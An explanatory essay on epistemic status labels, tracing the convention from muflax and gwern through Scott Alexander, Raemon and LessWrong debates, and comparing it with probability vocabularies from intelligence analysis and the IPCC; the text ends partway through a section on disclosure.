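# Epistemic status labels: how writers use them, and whether AI-generated text should carry them

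## What an epistemic status is and where the convention came from

An epistemic status is a short note, usually at the top of a text, in which the author says how confident they are in it and on what basis. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) The convention developed after 2011 on the blogs of rationalists, a loose community that is interested in how reasoning goes wrong and meets mainly on the forum LessWrong. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, later adopted it from them. There is no standard format, and the labels vary widely.

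Some epistemic statuses are only two words long. The pseudonymous essayist gwern rated an essay on spaced repetition, a way of memorising things by timed review, "highly likely", as Maggie Appleton shows in *Epistemic Disclosure*, a short guide to the practice. Readers learn how confident gwern is, but not why. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, began *Contra NYT On Economists On Education* by saying he was "still having a hard time believing I am right about this". He gave no probability, but said he had double-checked and asked readers to tell him what he had missed. In *Epistemic Effort*, Raemon (2016) reported that he had thought seriously about his proposal for five minutes, had considered a little how one might test it, and had spent 45 minutes writing. He was ">80% confident this is worth trying", which is a weaker claim than being 80% confident that it would work.

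People on LessWrong have disagreed about whether an epistemic status includes the degree of confidence or only the reasons for it. In a thread titled *somebody explain the word epistemic to me*, one person insisted that it includes only the reasons. On that view, "It's written in a textbook" is an epistemic status because it gives the origin of a claim, even though it leaves out how far the speaker trusts the textbook. Another answer in the thread included both. The wider sense fits the labels that writers produce, and it helps to have separate words for the parts. A confidence label, such as "highly likely", indicates how likely a claim is to be true. A process claim, such as "I double-checked", describes what the author did. Writers use the term "epistemic effort" for a note that covers only the work behind a text, such as "Read four papers, asked one specialist, spent two days."

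A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the claim in its sentence, like "probably" in "this drug probably shortens a cold". Calibration is how closely an author's stated confidence matches how often the claims turn out true. If a well-calibrated author labels fifty claims "80%", about forty of them should be true. Calibration therefore has to be judged over many labels. One essay marked "80%" that turns out wrong is only weak evidence of poor calibration, because one in five such essays should be wrong.

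### Old texts and changed minds

The convention began as a way of dealing with old writing. *Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011; last modified 3 September) explains the markers muflax had put all over his site. He had changed his mind about some of his writing but did not want to throw it away. If he left it up without comment, "someone might think I still endorsed" it. So he marked each text to show whether he still believed it, believed part of it, or had never believed it at all. He found fiction hard to label because he believed some aspects of his stories, and he advised readers not to base their view of the world on it.

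A marker of this kind records an author's attitude toward a text. That attitude can change even when the text doesn't, and muflax wanted visitors to see when it had. He gave no probabilities and did not describe his evidence. His page on markers, for example, is simply marked "believed". He also thought it very valuable to notice when you change your mind, which an author has to do to keep the markers up to date. He contrasted them with the stance of the novelist Robert Anton Wilson ("RAW"), who professed to be agnostic about everything. A blanket disclaimer like that would have been less work, but it would not have shown visitors which texts muflax had abandoned and which he stood by.

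### Gwern's probability words

Old texts were a bigger problem for gwern because he never meant to finish his. He set up his site for "Long Content", his name for essays that he revises over years or decades, as opposed to blog posts that a few people read and then forget. In *About This Website* he says that he "stole the idea" of tagging them from muflax. He kept three of muflax's tags: "log" for collections of data or links that record what happened without judging it, "emotional" for personal writing that the author does not endorse, and "fiction". He replaced the rest with a scale of probability words based on the Kesselman List of Estimative Words, which comes from intelligence analysis. The terms in his version are "certain", "highly likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely", "highly unlikely", "remote" and "impossible". He chose "possible" to replace a clumsier phrase about chances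 being a little better or less.

With this change, readers could see how likely gwern thought the ideas were to be right, whereas muflax's markers had shown whether the author stood by the text. Gwern called the tag "belief" in an older version of his explanation, Appleton found it under the name "certainty", and gwern now calls it "confidence". It also became respectable to publish something with a low rating. Texts on muflax's site that the author no longer believed were mostly leftovers, but gwern points out that an idea may deserve an essay even if it is very wrong, and that an unlikely idea may be worth studying if the potential benefit is large enough.

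Gwern's definition lets the words express his sense either of how much support an essay has or of how probable it is that its main ideas are correct, and these can differ. A careful essay on an unlikely idea may support every step well and still be wrong, while a hasty note may happen to be true. The labels are also hard to check. An essay's main ideas rarely come with a date by which anyone can mark them right or wrong, so nobody can easily work out whether his "likely" essays turn out to be correct more often than his "possible" ones. He was aware of the general difficulty and describes an experiment with adding dated predictions to his pages to get some feedback over time.

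He did keep confidence separate from completeness and importance, which readers easily confuse with it. A "status" tag records how complete a page is, from "notes" through "draft" and "in progress" to "finished", and a score from 0 to 10 records how much the topic matters. A finished essay can therefore be tagged "unlikely", and a page of rough notes can have a high importance score.

Issa Rice, who copied both the completion tags and the belief tags for his own site, explains in *Belief* what a belief tag does for a writer. He argues that anyone who publishes a page also implies that they believe its content strongly enough to publish it. This implication makes people reluctant to publish anything unconventional or half-worked. A tag lets the author withdraw the implication while leaving the page up. Rice concedes that the withdrawal is incomplete, since a suspicious reader can still hold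 it against someone that they were willing to publish a heresy at all, even under the tag "unlikely". In practice he uses the tags mostly as shorthand for saying that he has thought about the topic only briefly and that nobody should take the page very seriously. In a companion page, *Status*, he notes that simple labels make the process standard but may lack the precision that a particular piece needs.

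### Scott Alexander's free text

An early dated example appears above Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he published on his LiveJournal on 3 January 2013, before he started Slate Star Codex. (The surviving copy derives from a 2018 snapshot, so the text may have been edited after publication.) He wrote under the words "Epistemic Status" that he was probably just approaching "the bog-standard idea of compartmentalization from a different angle". He did not know whether anyone had called compartmentalization a good thing before, but he bet that someone had.

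Nothing on gwern's scale could have expressed this, because Alexander is fairly sure of himself here but doubts whether the idea is new. Free text let him report whichever doubt mattered for the post. Appleton collected several of his later labels, including "total conjecture", "more crackpottish than usual" and "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original". Above one of his regular link collections, he warned that he had not verified each link and that commenters usually caught two or three wrong or misleading ones per post. That last label is unusually informative because it gives readers something close to an error rate, based on experience.

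The purpose shifted again with Appleton, who describes labels as a way to set readers' expectations. Online readers know almost nothing about how a stranger came to write a piece, so when they disagree with it they tend to assume the worst, for instance that the author wrote it quickly without looking anything up. Sometimes the author did, and Appleton thinks this is fine if the author says so at the start. A label like Alexander's is a bit like a speaker's remark before a talk about what kind of thing the audience will hear and how much they should rely on it.

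The usual account of who borrowed from whom comes from an August 2018 comment by the LessWrong user quanticle on Raemon (2018), *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*. According to quanticle, Alexander took the idea from gwern, who took it from muflax. Gwern confirms that he took it from muflax, but the link from gwern to Alexander rests on quanticle's word. The dates just about allow it. *Recent updates to gwern.net (2012-2013)* lists "metadata like tags" among the changes gwern had made since late 2011, without naming the belief tag, and Alexander's LiveJournal post falls within that period. But Alexander's heading, "Epistemic Status", is closer to muflax's "epistemic state" than to gwern's "belief", so he may also have known muflax's version.

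quanticle was on weaker ground about what the labels were for, holding that their original purpose was to give everyone a standard set of words, so that people could compare how confident they were and reach agreement faster. That is a fair description of what gwern's scale might do if many writers adopted it. It does not describe muflax, who was sorting his own archive and said nothing about comparing himself with others.

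Most later writers followed Alexander's form. Chris Krycho credited LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and the blogger Sarah Constantin when he announced, in a post called *Epistemic Status*, that he would add such a header to his own blog. He planned to use it selectively, on controversial posts and on posts where readers might think he was trying to persuade them when he was only playing with an idea. Gordon Seidoh Worley, a LessWrong user, wrote in the 2018 thread that the convention put him off a little, partly because it often felt like copying something Alexander does.

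### Reporting the work

In November 2016 Raemon wrote that he was pleased to see the epistemic status reach "a critical mass of adoption", though this was an impression not based on a count. He wanted to develop the habit further. Writers had been reporting how confident they were, and he asked them to report their epistemic effort: "what steps did you actually take to make sure this was accurate?" He gave eight examples, in order of increasing effort. A writer might have "thought about it musingly", set a timer for five minutes and looked seriously for flaws, talked to people whose judgement they respect, thought about how to test the idea, thought about how to build a model that makes predictions, done an empirical test, reviewed the literature, or run a randomised controlled trial.

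Raemon chose this order deliberately. He had some background in game design and had read a few books on forming habits, and he reasoned that people put more effort into thinking well when the steps are clear, when they see others taking them, and when each one brings a small reward. The first steps had to be easy so that newcomers would start, and there would always be a slightly harder one to try next. He said that this reasoning only seemed likely to him and that he had not tested it. His only evidence was his own experience of writing the post. He had planned a quick two-paragraph post, realised that he ought to follow his own advice, and ended up with a longer one that included the results of his five minutes' thought. One of these was the worry that people would make token efforts and give them grand names.

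Earlier labels described texts that were already written. Raemon hoped that an "epistemic effort" label would lead writers to change a text before anyone else saw it. A writer who has to fill in that line and has nothing to put there may go and make some effort to report.

Writers soon combined the two kinds of note. A commenter, abramdemski, said he would keep the heading "epistemic status", start with a vague word such as "confident" or "speculative", and then add detail about the work. Raemon's own label in 2016 had included a confidence figure under the heading of effort. Two years later he marked his proposal for LessWrong as "my best guess", adding that he had talked to two or three people and that it "felt good to each of us". Devon Zuegel (2018), in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, used one line for status and another for effort. In a defence of the practice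 that resembles Rice's, Zuegel argues that mainstream publishing ties a piece to its author's identity, so that an attack on the piece is an attack on the person, and that a label admitting doubt in advance makes it less humiliating to turn out wrong.

### Reasoning transparency

A parallel idea came from professional report writers. On 1 December 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, published a guide to what it called "reasoning transparency". Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that readers of an analysis want to know "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer that, they need to know how the author did the research, what shortcuts the author took, how sure the author is of each claim and what supports it. Muehlhauser granted that scientific papers already help with some of this, through methods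 sections, open data and conflict-of-interest statements. But he complained that their authors often say little about how confident they are in particular claims, and may cite an entire book without a page number.

Muehlhauser advised writers to open with a linked summary, show which considerations matter most, and indicate confidence and support throughout the document. Bloggers' notes at the top of a post cover the whole post, but a long report may contain one claim that the writer has studied for months and another that the writer half remembers. Muehlhauser therefore attached his signals to single claims. In a report on insomnia treatments, he wrote that a certain measure of sleep "supposedly (I haven't checked)" agrees with the standard one. He also wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list fairly complete. A footnote made this testable by stating that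 he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a kind he specified.

Muehlhauser did not want precision like this everywhere, because it takes time. His extreme example was a review of the Against Malaria Foundation by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had 125 endnotes and gave a source or basis for nearly every substantive claim. He thought this would take most analysts more effort than it was worth. For marginal claims, he was content with "plausible" or "seems likely", even if an hour or more of research would have allowed a firmer statement.

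He also distinguished transparency from calibration, which matters for every label in this tradition. He wrote of one of his footnotes that the reader need not assume his predictions are well calibrated. The footnote was there to make clear what he was claiming and what support he thought he had. An author can be fully transparent in this sense and still be badly wrong, but transparency helps the reader see what to check. The guide later reached a wider audience through a cross-post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the person who posted it called reasoning transparency a key value of the movement.

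### The field that LessWrong considered

By August 2018 Raemon was helping to develop LessWrong, and he suggested adding an epistemic status field to the form for submitting posts. The field would have a text box and a menu with four settings. "Empty" was for old posts and anything that didn't fit the other settings. "Exploratory" was for brainstorming. "My best guess" meant that the author was fairly sure and ready for serious criticism. "Authoritative" meant that the author was making a clear claim and was confident that legible evidence supported it.

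Raemon intended the settings to guide commenters at least as much as to show an author's confidence. He wanted the site to deserve a reputation for sound thinking, but he also believed that new ideas need a looser, more playful stage. He thought commenters should join the brainstorm on an exploratory post and look for flaws in a best guess. He was responding partly to a recent post in which Sarah Constantin sounded much more confident than she was. When people complained, she said that checking every sentence for sufficient modesty made it harder for her to think. With a label, an author could state the doubt once and then write plainly. Another commenter, Adam Zerner, similarly said that a writer could leave out most hedges under the heading "my best guess".

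The discussion soon turned to whether authors should have to pick from a fixed list. Raemon also mentioned that several of the community's best-known writers, including Alexander, posted mainly on their own sites, so someone would have to add the field by hand whenever their work appeared on LessWrong.

The team seems never to have built it. Oliver Habryka, another of the site's developers, confirmed in the thread that they had roughly such a design in mind, but no announcement followed there. One later visitor complained that the site's labels were confusing and that he could not see how a newcomer would learn to read them. Around 2022 another reader, djradon, asked whether the proposed menu should include a "Synthetic" or "Machine-Generated" status, given the rise of AI-generated content.

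### A guide for newcomers

The Effective Altruism Forum explainer *Epistemic status* defines the note as a short disclaimer about how confident the author is, how much reputation they would stake on the post and what tests its thesis has passed. It suggests including the author's possible biases, their real reasons for the belief, their expertise, the hours they spent, and who gave feedback and what they thought. Writers of longer posts can label each section separately. The explainer does this in its section on jargon, which it labels as describing a harm that is real but may not be very big. In that section, the author recommends linking the phrase "epistemic status" to an explanation, because newcomers may find it baffling at the head of a post.

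One reason the explainer gives for these labels, which muflax didn't need when tidying his archive, is that members of a community who trust one another can become overconfident in a shared belief. Suppose Anna believes something because of a single piece of evidence, and Ben believes it because Anna does. Carl sees that two people agree and adopts the belief too. Anna and Ben then notice that Carl agrees with them and grow more confident. All three now hold the belief firmly, though there is still only one piece of evidence. If Ben had written at the top of his post that he was mostly relying on Anna, Carl could have recognized that the two of them weren't independent sources.

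## Deciding what the label should report

Carl needed to know where Ben's belief came from, so Ben's note would have helped him even if it had left out how confident Ben was. Readers of another post may need to know how long the author worked on it or who paid for it. A label that covered everything would be longer than some posts, so writers have to choose what to report.

### Confidence and the reasons for it

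The LessWrong user who wanted an epistemic status to contain only reasons thought these would let readers decide for themselves how far to believe a claim. Readers who know only how sure the author is have to take the claim on trust. The user pointed to a label whose author, writing about information security consulting, reported having one year's experience in a junior role, on five projects, and hearing similar things from a handful of other consultants. An opponent checked the twelve sample labels that included this one and found that ten of them also expressed some degree of confidence.

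Readers often can't tell how confident an author is from reasons alone. "I spent 40 hours on this" could come from an author who ended up convinced or from one who kept finding new problems. A bare "90%" is no better, because a stranger can't know how reliable the author's estimates are. Most writers will do best with a short statement of confidence and the one or two facts that explain it.

The Effective Altruism Forum explainer recommends reporting facts such as the author's real reasons, biases and reviewers. The real reasons are worth stating when the post mostly gives other ones. Someone may list six arguments for a conclusion that they believe because of a single conversation with a professional, and a commenter who refutes all six will be puzzled that the author hasn't changed their mind. Authors need to mention bias because they can't correct for it by choosing their confidence label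 carefully. If they take money from the organisation they are writing about, their confidence may itself be too high, and readers have to adjust for that. Authors who mention reviewers should also say what the reviewers thought of the draft, because "three people read a draft" means little on its own.

Intelligence analysts face the same choice. According to Sources and Methods (2019), a blog by a teacher in the intelligence programme at Mercyhurst University, a student named Josh Peterson searched the research for signs that an analyst is likely to be right. He found seven: good sources, independent sources that agree, knowledge of the subject, collaboration with other analysts, a structured method that improves forecasts, a task that isn't too complex, and enough time. Knowledge of the subject apparently matters less than people think. Nobody knows whether the list is complete or how much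 weight each item deserves, but it suggests what a blogger could mention besides credentials.

A writer can be unsure whether a claim is true or unsure whether they have understood it. In the comments on Raemon's 2018 proposal for LessWrong, a user called Pattern sorted the headers already in use, and listed "I'm pretty sure I understand general relativity" separately from "I'm pretty sure general relativity is right". A blogger can summarise a psychology experiment accurately and still mislead readers if the result later fails to replicate. Someone who writes "very confident" above such a summary should make clear whether they mean the summary or the result. Pattern also found legal disclaimers, warnings about politics or heavy mathematics, and notes of later corrections. These can be useful at the top of a post, but most don't help readers judge whether its claims are true.

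When space is short, it makes sense to prefer facts that readers can't learn from the text, such as that the author read only the abstracts, over facts they can check, such as the number of references. Readers also can't reliably tell the state of the draft, which gwern records under a separate tag, because a polished page can look finished when its author is still halfway through the literature.

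### Ten claims and one number

Suppose a post makes ten claims, each 90% likely to be true regardless of whether the others are. On average, nine of the ten will be true, but the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An author who writes "90% confident in this post" may mean that about nine-tenths of it is right, while a reader may think it has a 90% chance of containing no mistakes. For the reader to be correct, each claim would have to be about 99% likely to be true.

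Claims in real posts are rarely independent. If all ten come from the same dataset and are either all true or all false depending on whether it is right, the post has a 90% chance of containing no mistakes, compared with 35% if the claims were independent. The average number of true claims is nine in both cases.

The author may also have meant that the main conclusion is 90% likely, which depends on how the ten claims support it. If the argument needs all ten, it has only a 35% chance of being sound, although the conclusion could still be true for some other reason. If each claim is separate evidence for the conclusion, the conclusion can still be well supported when several of them are false, and may be more likely than any one of them. A label that names the claim, such as "90% confident that the new timetable will save money", leaves much less room for misunderstanding than "90% confident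 in this post".

One label is enough for a text with a single thesis. Gwern's tags, for example, rate an essay's overall ideas. Labels for each section suit a post whose parts rest on different work, such as a history the author researched for months followed by quick policy suggestions. Labels on individual claims, as in Muehlhauser's reports, are the most exact and take the most time. They also make the author's calibration easier to check. Someone who publishes ten posts a year needs five years to collect fifty labels at one per post, but only one year at five per post.

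Raemon's team at LessWrong was considering a "claims" feature, separate from the status field, in which authors would attach probabilities to particular statements and other users could add their own. He thought explicit confidence made more sense there than in the status field. The user quanticle liked the idea because PredictionBook, a site for recording predictions, had no room for the reasoning behind them.

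### How likely is "likely"?

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states should be considered "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent later wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the other man, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all worked on the text and agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

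Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this with a table. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but found the distinctions finer than their evidence could justify. So they started again from the numbers and kept five levels:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
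- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases like "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. The rules were also hard to enforce, because no one would tell the head of the CIA that his handwritten revision used a forbidden phrase. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for persuading people one at a time.

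Gwern adapted a list from Rachel Kesselman's thesis, *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (2008). She examined 50 words in the key judgements of American intelligence estimates from the 1950s onward and found little consistency. The most common was "will", with over 700 uses, which troubled her because analysts should never be completely certain. Her list was a proposal, though gwern described it as the CIA's standard vocabulary in a comment at Econlib (2017). A quotation in Foreknowledge's *Analysts' judgement of probability* (2012) shows that she expected others to revise it.

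Some copies of the list differ from the original. One that circulated on LessWrong leaves out "almost certain" and gives its range, 86–99%, to "highly likely", leaving no phrase for 71–85%. It also starts "highly unlikely" at 13% instead of 16%, so it overlaps with "remote". Gwern's scale has no "almost certain" either, and his page gives no percentages, so readers can't tell whether an essay he rates "highly likely" has a probability of about 80% or about 90%. He also uses "possible" for chances near even, whereas Kent used it for odds he couldn't estimate.

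Even a correct copy would leave open what readers understand by the words. Adam Kucharski's *CAPphrase* published data from an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, in random order. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the median answer for each phrase and the range of the middle 80% of answers. The table compares these figures with Kesselman's ranges.

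| Phrase | Kesselman's range | Median answer in Kucharski's quiz | Middle 80% of answers, from Thimons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | not asked | not asked |
| Almost certain | 86–99% | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 71–85% | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 56–70% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Chances a little better (or less) | 46–55% | not asked | not asked |
| Unlikely | 31–45% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Highly unlikely | 16–30% | 5% | 1–20% |
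| Remote (in the quiz, "remote chance") | 1–15% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Impossibility | 0% | not asked | not asked |

People disagree about "likely" by some 25 percentage points even after the most extreme answers are excluded. A bigger problem with adopting Kesselman's list is that it doesn't match ordinary usage. No more than one person in ten put "unlikely" above 30%, yet on her scale the word starts at 31%. An author who follows the list will write "unlikely" for a 40% chance, and a typical reader will think of 20%. At least half the participants put "highly likely" at 90% or more, which Kesselman would call "almost certain".

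The participants chose to take a quiz about probability words, most lived in Britain or the United States, and many were highly educated, so a more varied audience might well disagree more. The mismatch probably isn't a quirk of this quiz, because an older study found a similar pattern. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put "quite likely" at 79% on average but "quite unlikely" at 11%, rather than the 21% that would mirror it. People seem to hear "unlikely" as the stronger word, whereas Kesselman's ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" are close to mirror images.

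Answers in the quiz varied most for "realistic possibility", with the middle 80% ranging from 25% to 80%. British intelligence analysts officially use the phrase for a 40–50% chance, as Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and newspaper headlines regularly use it without the definition.

Official definitions also differ. In the Fourth Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, "likely" means a probability above 66%. *Words of estimative probability (Wikipedia article; CIA website)* lists that scale alongside one from a 2014 risk assessment at Imperial College London, where "likely" begins at 50%. The word covers 60–90% on a British defence ministry scale in Foreknowledge. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", whereas Kesselman's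 list has only one phrase for each percentage.

According to Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, the most common recommendation for avoiding these problems is to use numbers. The teacher behind Sources and Methods accepts that numbers may be better, but still starts his students on words tied to numerical ranges. He does this partly out of tradition. He also worries that people fixate on a number once they have seen it, and he doesn't want analysts to spend hours arguing over 81% or 83% when they could agree on "highly likely".

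A blogger usually has no committee to satisfy, so the only strong objection to numbers is that readers may take "80%" for a measurement. In practice, people give such figures coarsely. More than half of the estimates Kucharski collected were multiples of ten, and almost another third ended in a five. A writer uneasy about "80%" can write "roughly 70–90%", which shows that the estimate is coarse and is still much clearer than "likely". Anyone who prefers words can print the range beside them.

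### Likelihood and the quality of the evidence

A percentage doesn't show how much work went into it. Sources and Methods illustrates this with two analysts who both conclude that the economy of an invented country, Yougaria, is likely to grow by 3–4% over the next year. One is a beginner with weak sources and a tight deadline. The other is an economist with excellent sources who has forecast this economy well for years. Their estimates are identical, but a government would be wise to hesitate before spending money based on the beginner's.

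Analysts therefore add a separate statement of "analytic confidence", which may be low, moderate or high. It is easier to think of this as a guide to how far the estimate might move with more research. You can be 50% sure that a fair coin will land heads, and 50% sure that one football team you have never heard of will beat another. Ten minutes' reading could change your estimate for the match, but not for the coin. The blog's author describes analytic confidence as the odds that the analyst is wrong, which is a little confusing because an analyst who calls something 70% likely has already allowed for a 30% chance of being wrong.

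The sample estimate for Yougaria has moderate analytic confidence because, the analyst explains, there was enough time, the task was fairly simple and the sources agreed, but none of them was of high quality. Foreknowledge includes a more compact version proposed by the columnist Michael Schrage, who wanted analysts to attach two numbers to every report, one for the quality of their evidence and one for their confidence in the conclusion.

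IPCC authors separate confidence from probability for a similar reason. Some effects they report are well understood and others have been examined in only a few studies, and a probability alone could make both look equally secure. Since the Fifth Assessment they have rated the amount of evidence and how well it agrees, and used those ratings to assign a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Where they can also estimate a probability, they give it in separate terms such as "likely" and "very likely".

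Bloggers can report both their confidence and the evidence behind it in a few words. "About 70%, from one small study" and "about 70%, after reading every trial I could find" should lead to the same bet today. But a reader with time to investigate will learn more by starting with the claim based on one small study.

### A fixed list or free text

In 2018, LessWrong users argued about whether writers should word their own labels. The user quanticle would support Raemon's status field only if authors had to pick from a menu like Raemon's, which ran from "Exploratory" to "Authoritative". quanticle argued that free text had produced statuses like "Casual", and that most were so uninformative that they were best ignored. With fixed categories, readers could compare posts and the site's software could filter them.

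Vladimir Nesov compared such menus to multiple-choice tests "where every option is at least slightly wrong" and you have to affirm one anyway. He also saw little value in an official text box, which would only remind people to write something. quanticle replied that losing nuance hurts the writer but helps the reader, who can classify the post more quickly.

Adam Zerner thought that even the label "Casual" was informative. He took it to mean that the author had done little research and sought little feedback. Since the author had claimed neither strong confidence nor strong doubt, he guessed that their confidence was somewhere in between. Said Achmiz objected that readers can only make such guesses if they share a good deal of culture with the writer. He had been reading this community's work since before LessWrong existed and still often lacked the context. He said free text was fine for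 a tight-knit, insular community, but a site that wanted to address the public needed standards. Zerner preferred to warn authors about hidden assumptions and let them keep using the labels. Achmiz thought authors had abused the labels badly enough to justify a moratorium.

The research on probability words supports Achmiz. If thousands of educated people can't agree on what "realistic possibility" means, newcomers are unlikely to agree on what "Casual" means. But the research is also a problem for quanticle, because readers won't all interpret a word the same way just because authors chose it from a menu. The site would have to show the definition wherever the label appeared.

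Raemon's single menu of options can't record both confidence and evidence, which vary separately. An author who is very sure because of twenty years' private experience can't show readers the evidence that "Authoritative" calls for, but "Exploratory" doesn't fit either. When a user called ESRogs asked whether he had tried the labels on existing posts, Raemon said he hadn't. He could already imagine people wanting an option for an idea they had thought about a little but wouldn't call their best guess. However, he was wary of adding more options in case the choice paralysed authors.

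Raemon and quanticle nearly agreed in the end, with quanticle willing to accept Raemon's text box if it held perhaps 140 characters and opened only after the author had chosen a setting. In reply to Nesov, Raemon also suggested making both the setting and the text box optional. A standard word followed by a short explanation seems best for a site with many authors, since readers can sort posts by the word and get the details from the explanation. On a personal blog there is less to compare, and the explanation matters more.

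Length is a drawback too. Chris Leong, another commenter, pointed out that a label at the top of a post uses up the preview text that persuades people to open it. He had started putting his notes after the first paragraph.

### Rewriting a vague label

Imagine a post arguing that a town's secondary school should start at nine o'clock instead of eight. The author has written "Epistemic status: pretty confident, not an expert, usual caveats apply." Readers can't tell which claim the author is confident about, how confident "pretty confident" is, or what the usual caveats are. After answering those questions, the author might write:

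> Epistemic status: my best guess. I'm about 85% sure that a nine o'clock start would give pupils more sleep, and about 60% sure that it would raise average exam marks within two years. I read four studies on sleep in full, and they agree. I found one study on marks, from another country, and read only the abstract, so the 60% could easily change. I spent a weekend on this, have no training in the subject, and have two children at the school who hate getting up. A teacher there read a draft and thinks I underestimate the problem with the buses.

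The two claims have separate numbers because a reader might accept one and reject the other. The label still includes "not an expert", but readers now also learn what the author did to make up for it. They can start checking with the teacher's objection, and the mention of the children gives them a reason to check. If there is room for only two sentences, the author should keep the one with the percentages and the one about the abstract. A school governor hoping for better exam results would need to know how little evidence supports that part of the argument.

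## How writers misuse the label, and what its defenders say

A label as specific as the one for the school post takes some work to write, but a writer can put almost anything in a free-text label. In the 2018 thread about Raemon's proposal, quanticle complained that authors mostly used such labels to "signal how witty and subversive they are". One of quanticle's friends had a Tumblr blog of epistemic statuses with nothing epistemic about them. According to quanticle, Scott Alexander had used free text mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts, and the trouble began when others copied the format without that purpose.

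Raemon had also noticed more joke labels over the previous year and wanted to discourage them, partly because they are only funny when most labels are serious. But he thought the drawbacks of quanticle's remedy, a fixed list, were too great. He also defended a label that quanticle had cited as a bad example, in which the author called a post political, opinionated and personal. He said that this description, placed after the word "exploratory", would give readers real information about how to approach the post.

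Bad labels are no reason for a careful writer to stop writing good ones. But they do hurt careful writers, because readers who see enough joke labels stop reading labels. quanticle already ignored most of them, and presumably missed some useful ones.

### Permission to publish rough work

Some writers use labels to excuse weak work, and Devon Zuegel admits to it. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, she finds it hilarious that readers praise her labels, since she adopted them as "a hack in order to publish half-baked ideas". She had written a well-researched essay about Singapore which claimed that totalitarian government might make sense at a very small scale, but she could argue just as well for the opposite, which her intuition favoured. She left the essay in a folder for years. Then she described it to a friend, noticed that she was comfortable doing so because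 she could explain how little she believed it, and realised that she could do the same in print.

The work in that case wasn't weak. Zuegel was only afraid that readers would take the essay for her settled view, and a label addresses that fear well. But she also uses labels to publish unpolished writing. She dictated the post about laziness to transcription software and read it over once. She says that she could make it much better but with diminishing returns, and that readers are less indignant about obvious gaps when they know how deep an author went.

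Whether this is a good trade depends partly on the size of the audience. An hour of editing is a lot for a post meant for ten friends, but if a thousand readers each need an extra minute to work out what the author meant, they lose more than sixteen hours in total. Raemon hoped in 2016 that having to report their effort would lead writers to put in more, but Zuegel found that reporting it made it easier to stop. Her best defence is that a writer who didn't publish a rough post would often publish nothing. That was true of the Singapore essay, but a writer who uses this defence every time will publish a lot of unchecked claims.

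### Two words of jargon

Some people on LessWrong object to the phrase "epistemic status" itself. They say that "confidence level" would do just as well, or that a writer could delete the phrase and keep the rest of the note. The school label, for example, would be just as clear if it read only "My best guess. I'm about 85% sure that a nine o'clock start would give pupils more sleep."

Defenders of the phrase answer that it covers more than confidence. Suppose one person calls a claim in physics very likely and another calls it certainly false. Their confidence levels only show that they disagree. It helps to learn that one is a physics professor and the other has thought about physics on their own for years. This is a good reason not to rename the note "confidence level", but it doesn't answer the suggestion to delete the heading. A heading helps regular readers find the note or skip it.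 It does very little for a general audience, and an author writing for one may as well leave it out.

### Putting the doubt in the sentences

Gordon Seidoh Worley's advice in the 2018 thread was to "just be a better writer" and deal with uncertainty in the body of the text. He admitted that he sometimes opened his own posts with an apology that set expectations and might say how sure he was, so he was objecting partly to the format.

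Raemon replied that Sarah Constantin finds it hard to think and sound modest at the same time, a problem he thought was common in the community. People state strong opinions but hold them loosely, because this gives them a model concrete enough to be wrong, yet they sound as if they had found the one true answer. The community could ask them all to become much better writers or let them state their confidence separately. Worley answered that he, by contrast, finds that imagining how readers will take his words helps him think, and that choosing words to fit his confidence shows him what he really means.

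Both of them may be right about themselves, but Constantin's difficulty is mainly with drafting. Someone who thinks best in bold sentences can draft that way and add "probably" where needed before publishing. A label such as "my best guess" above a post with twenty assertions also can't show readers which ones the author looked up and which ones the author guessed. Hedging all twenty would tire readers and hide the hedges that matter. One hedge per doubtful claim is usually enough, so "I think this is true" or "this seems true" is better than "I think this seems true".

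### False assurance

The Effective Altruism Forum explainer describes epistemic statuses as often useful, but not always necessary or even helpful, and warns that they can give writers false confidence that they have qualified their work enough. Readers often accept a post's conclusion even when the note above it calls the post rough thoughts, especially if the author has some standing. The explainer therefore advises very uncertain authors to repeat their doubts in the body.

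Psychologists have studied a similar problem with conflicts of interest, as when a doctor prescribes a drug whose manufacturer pays her. The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title contains the full design and results.

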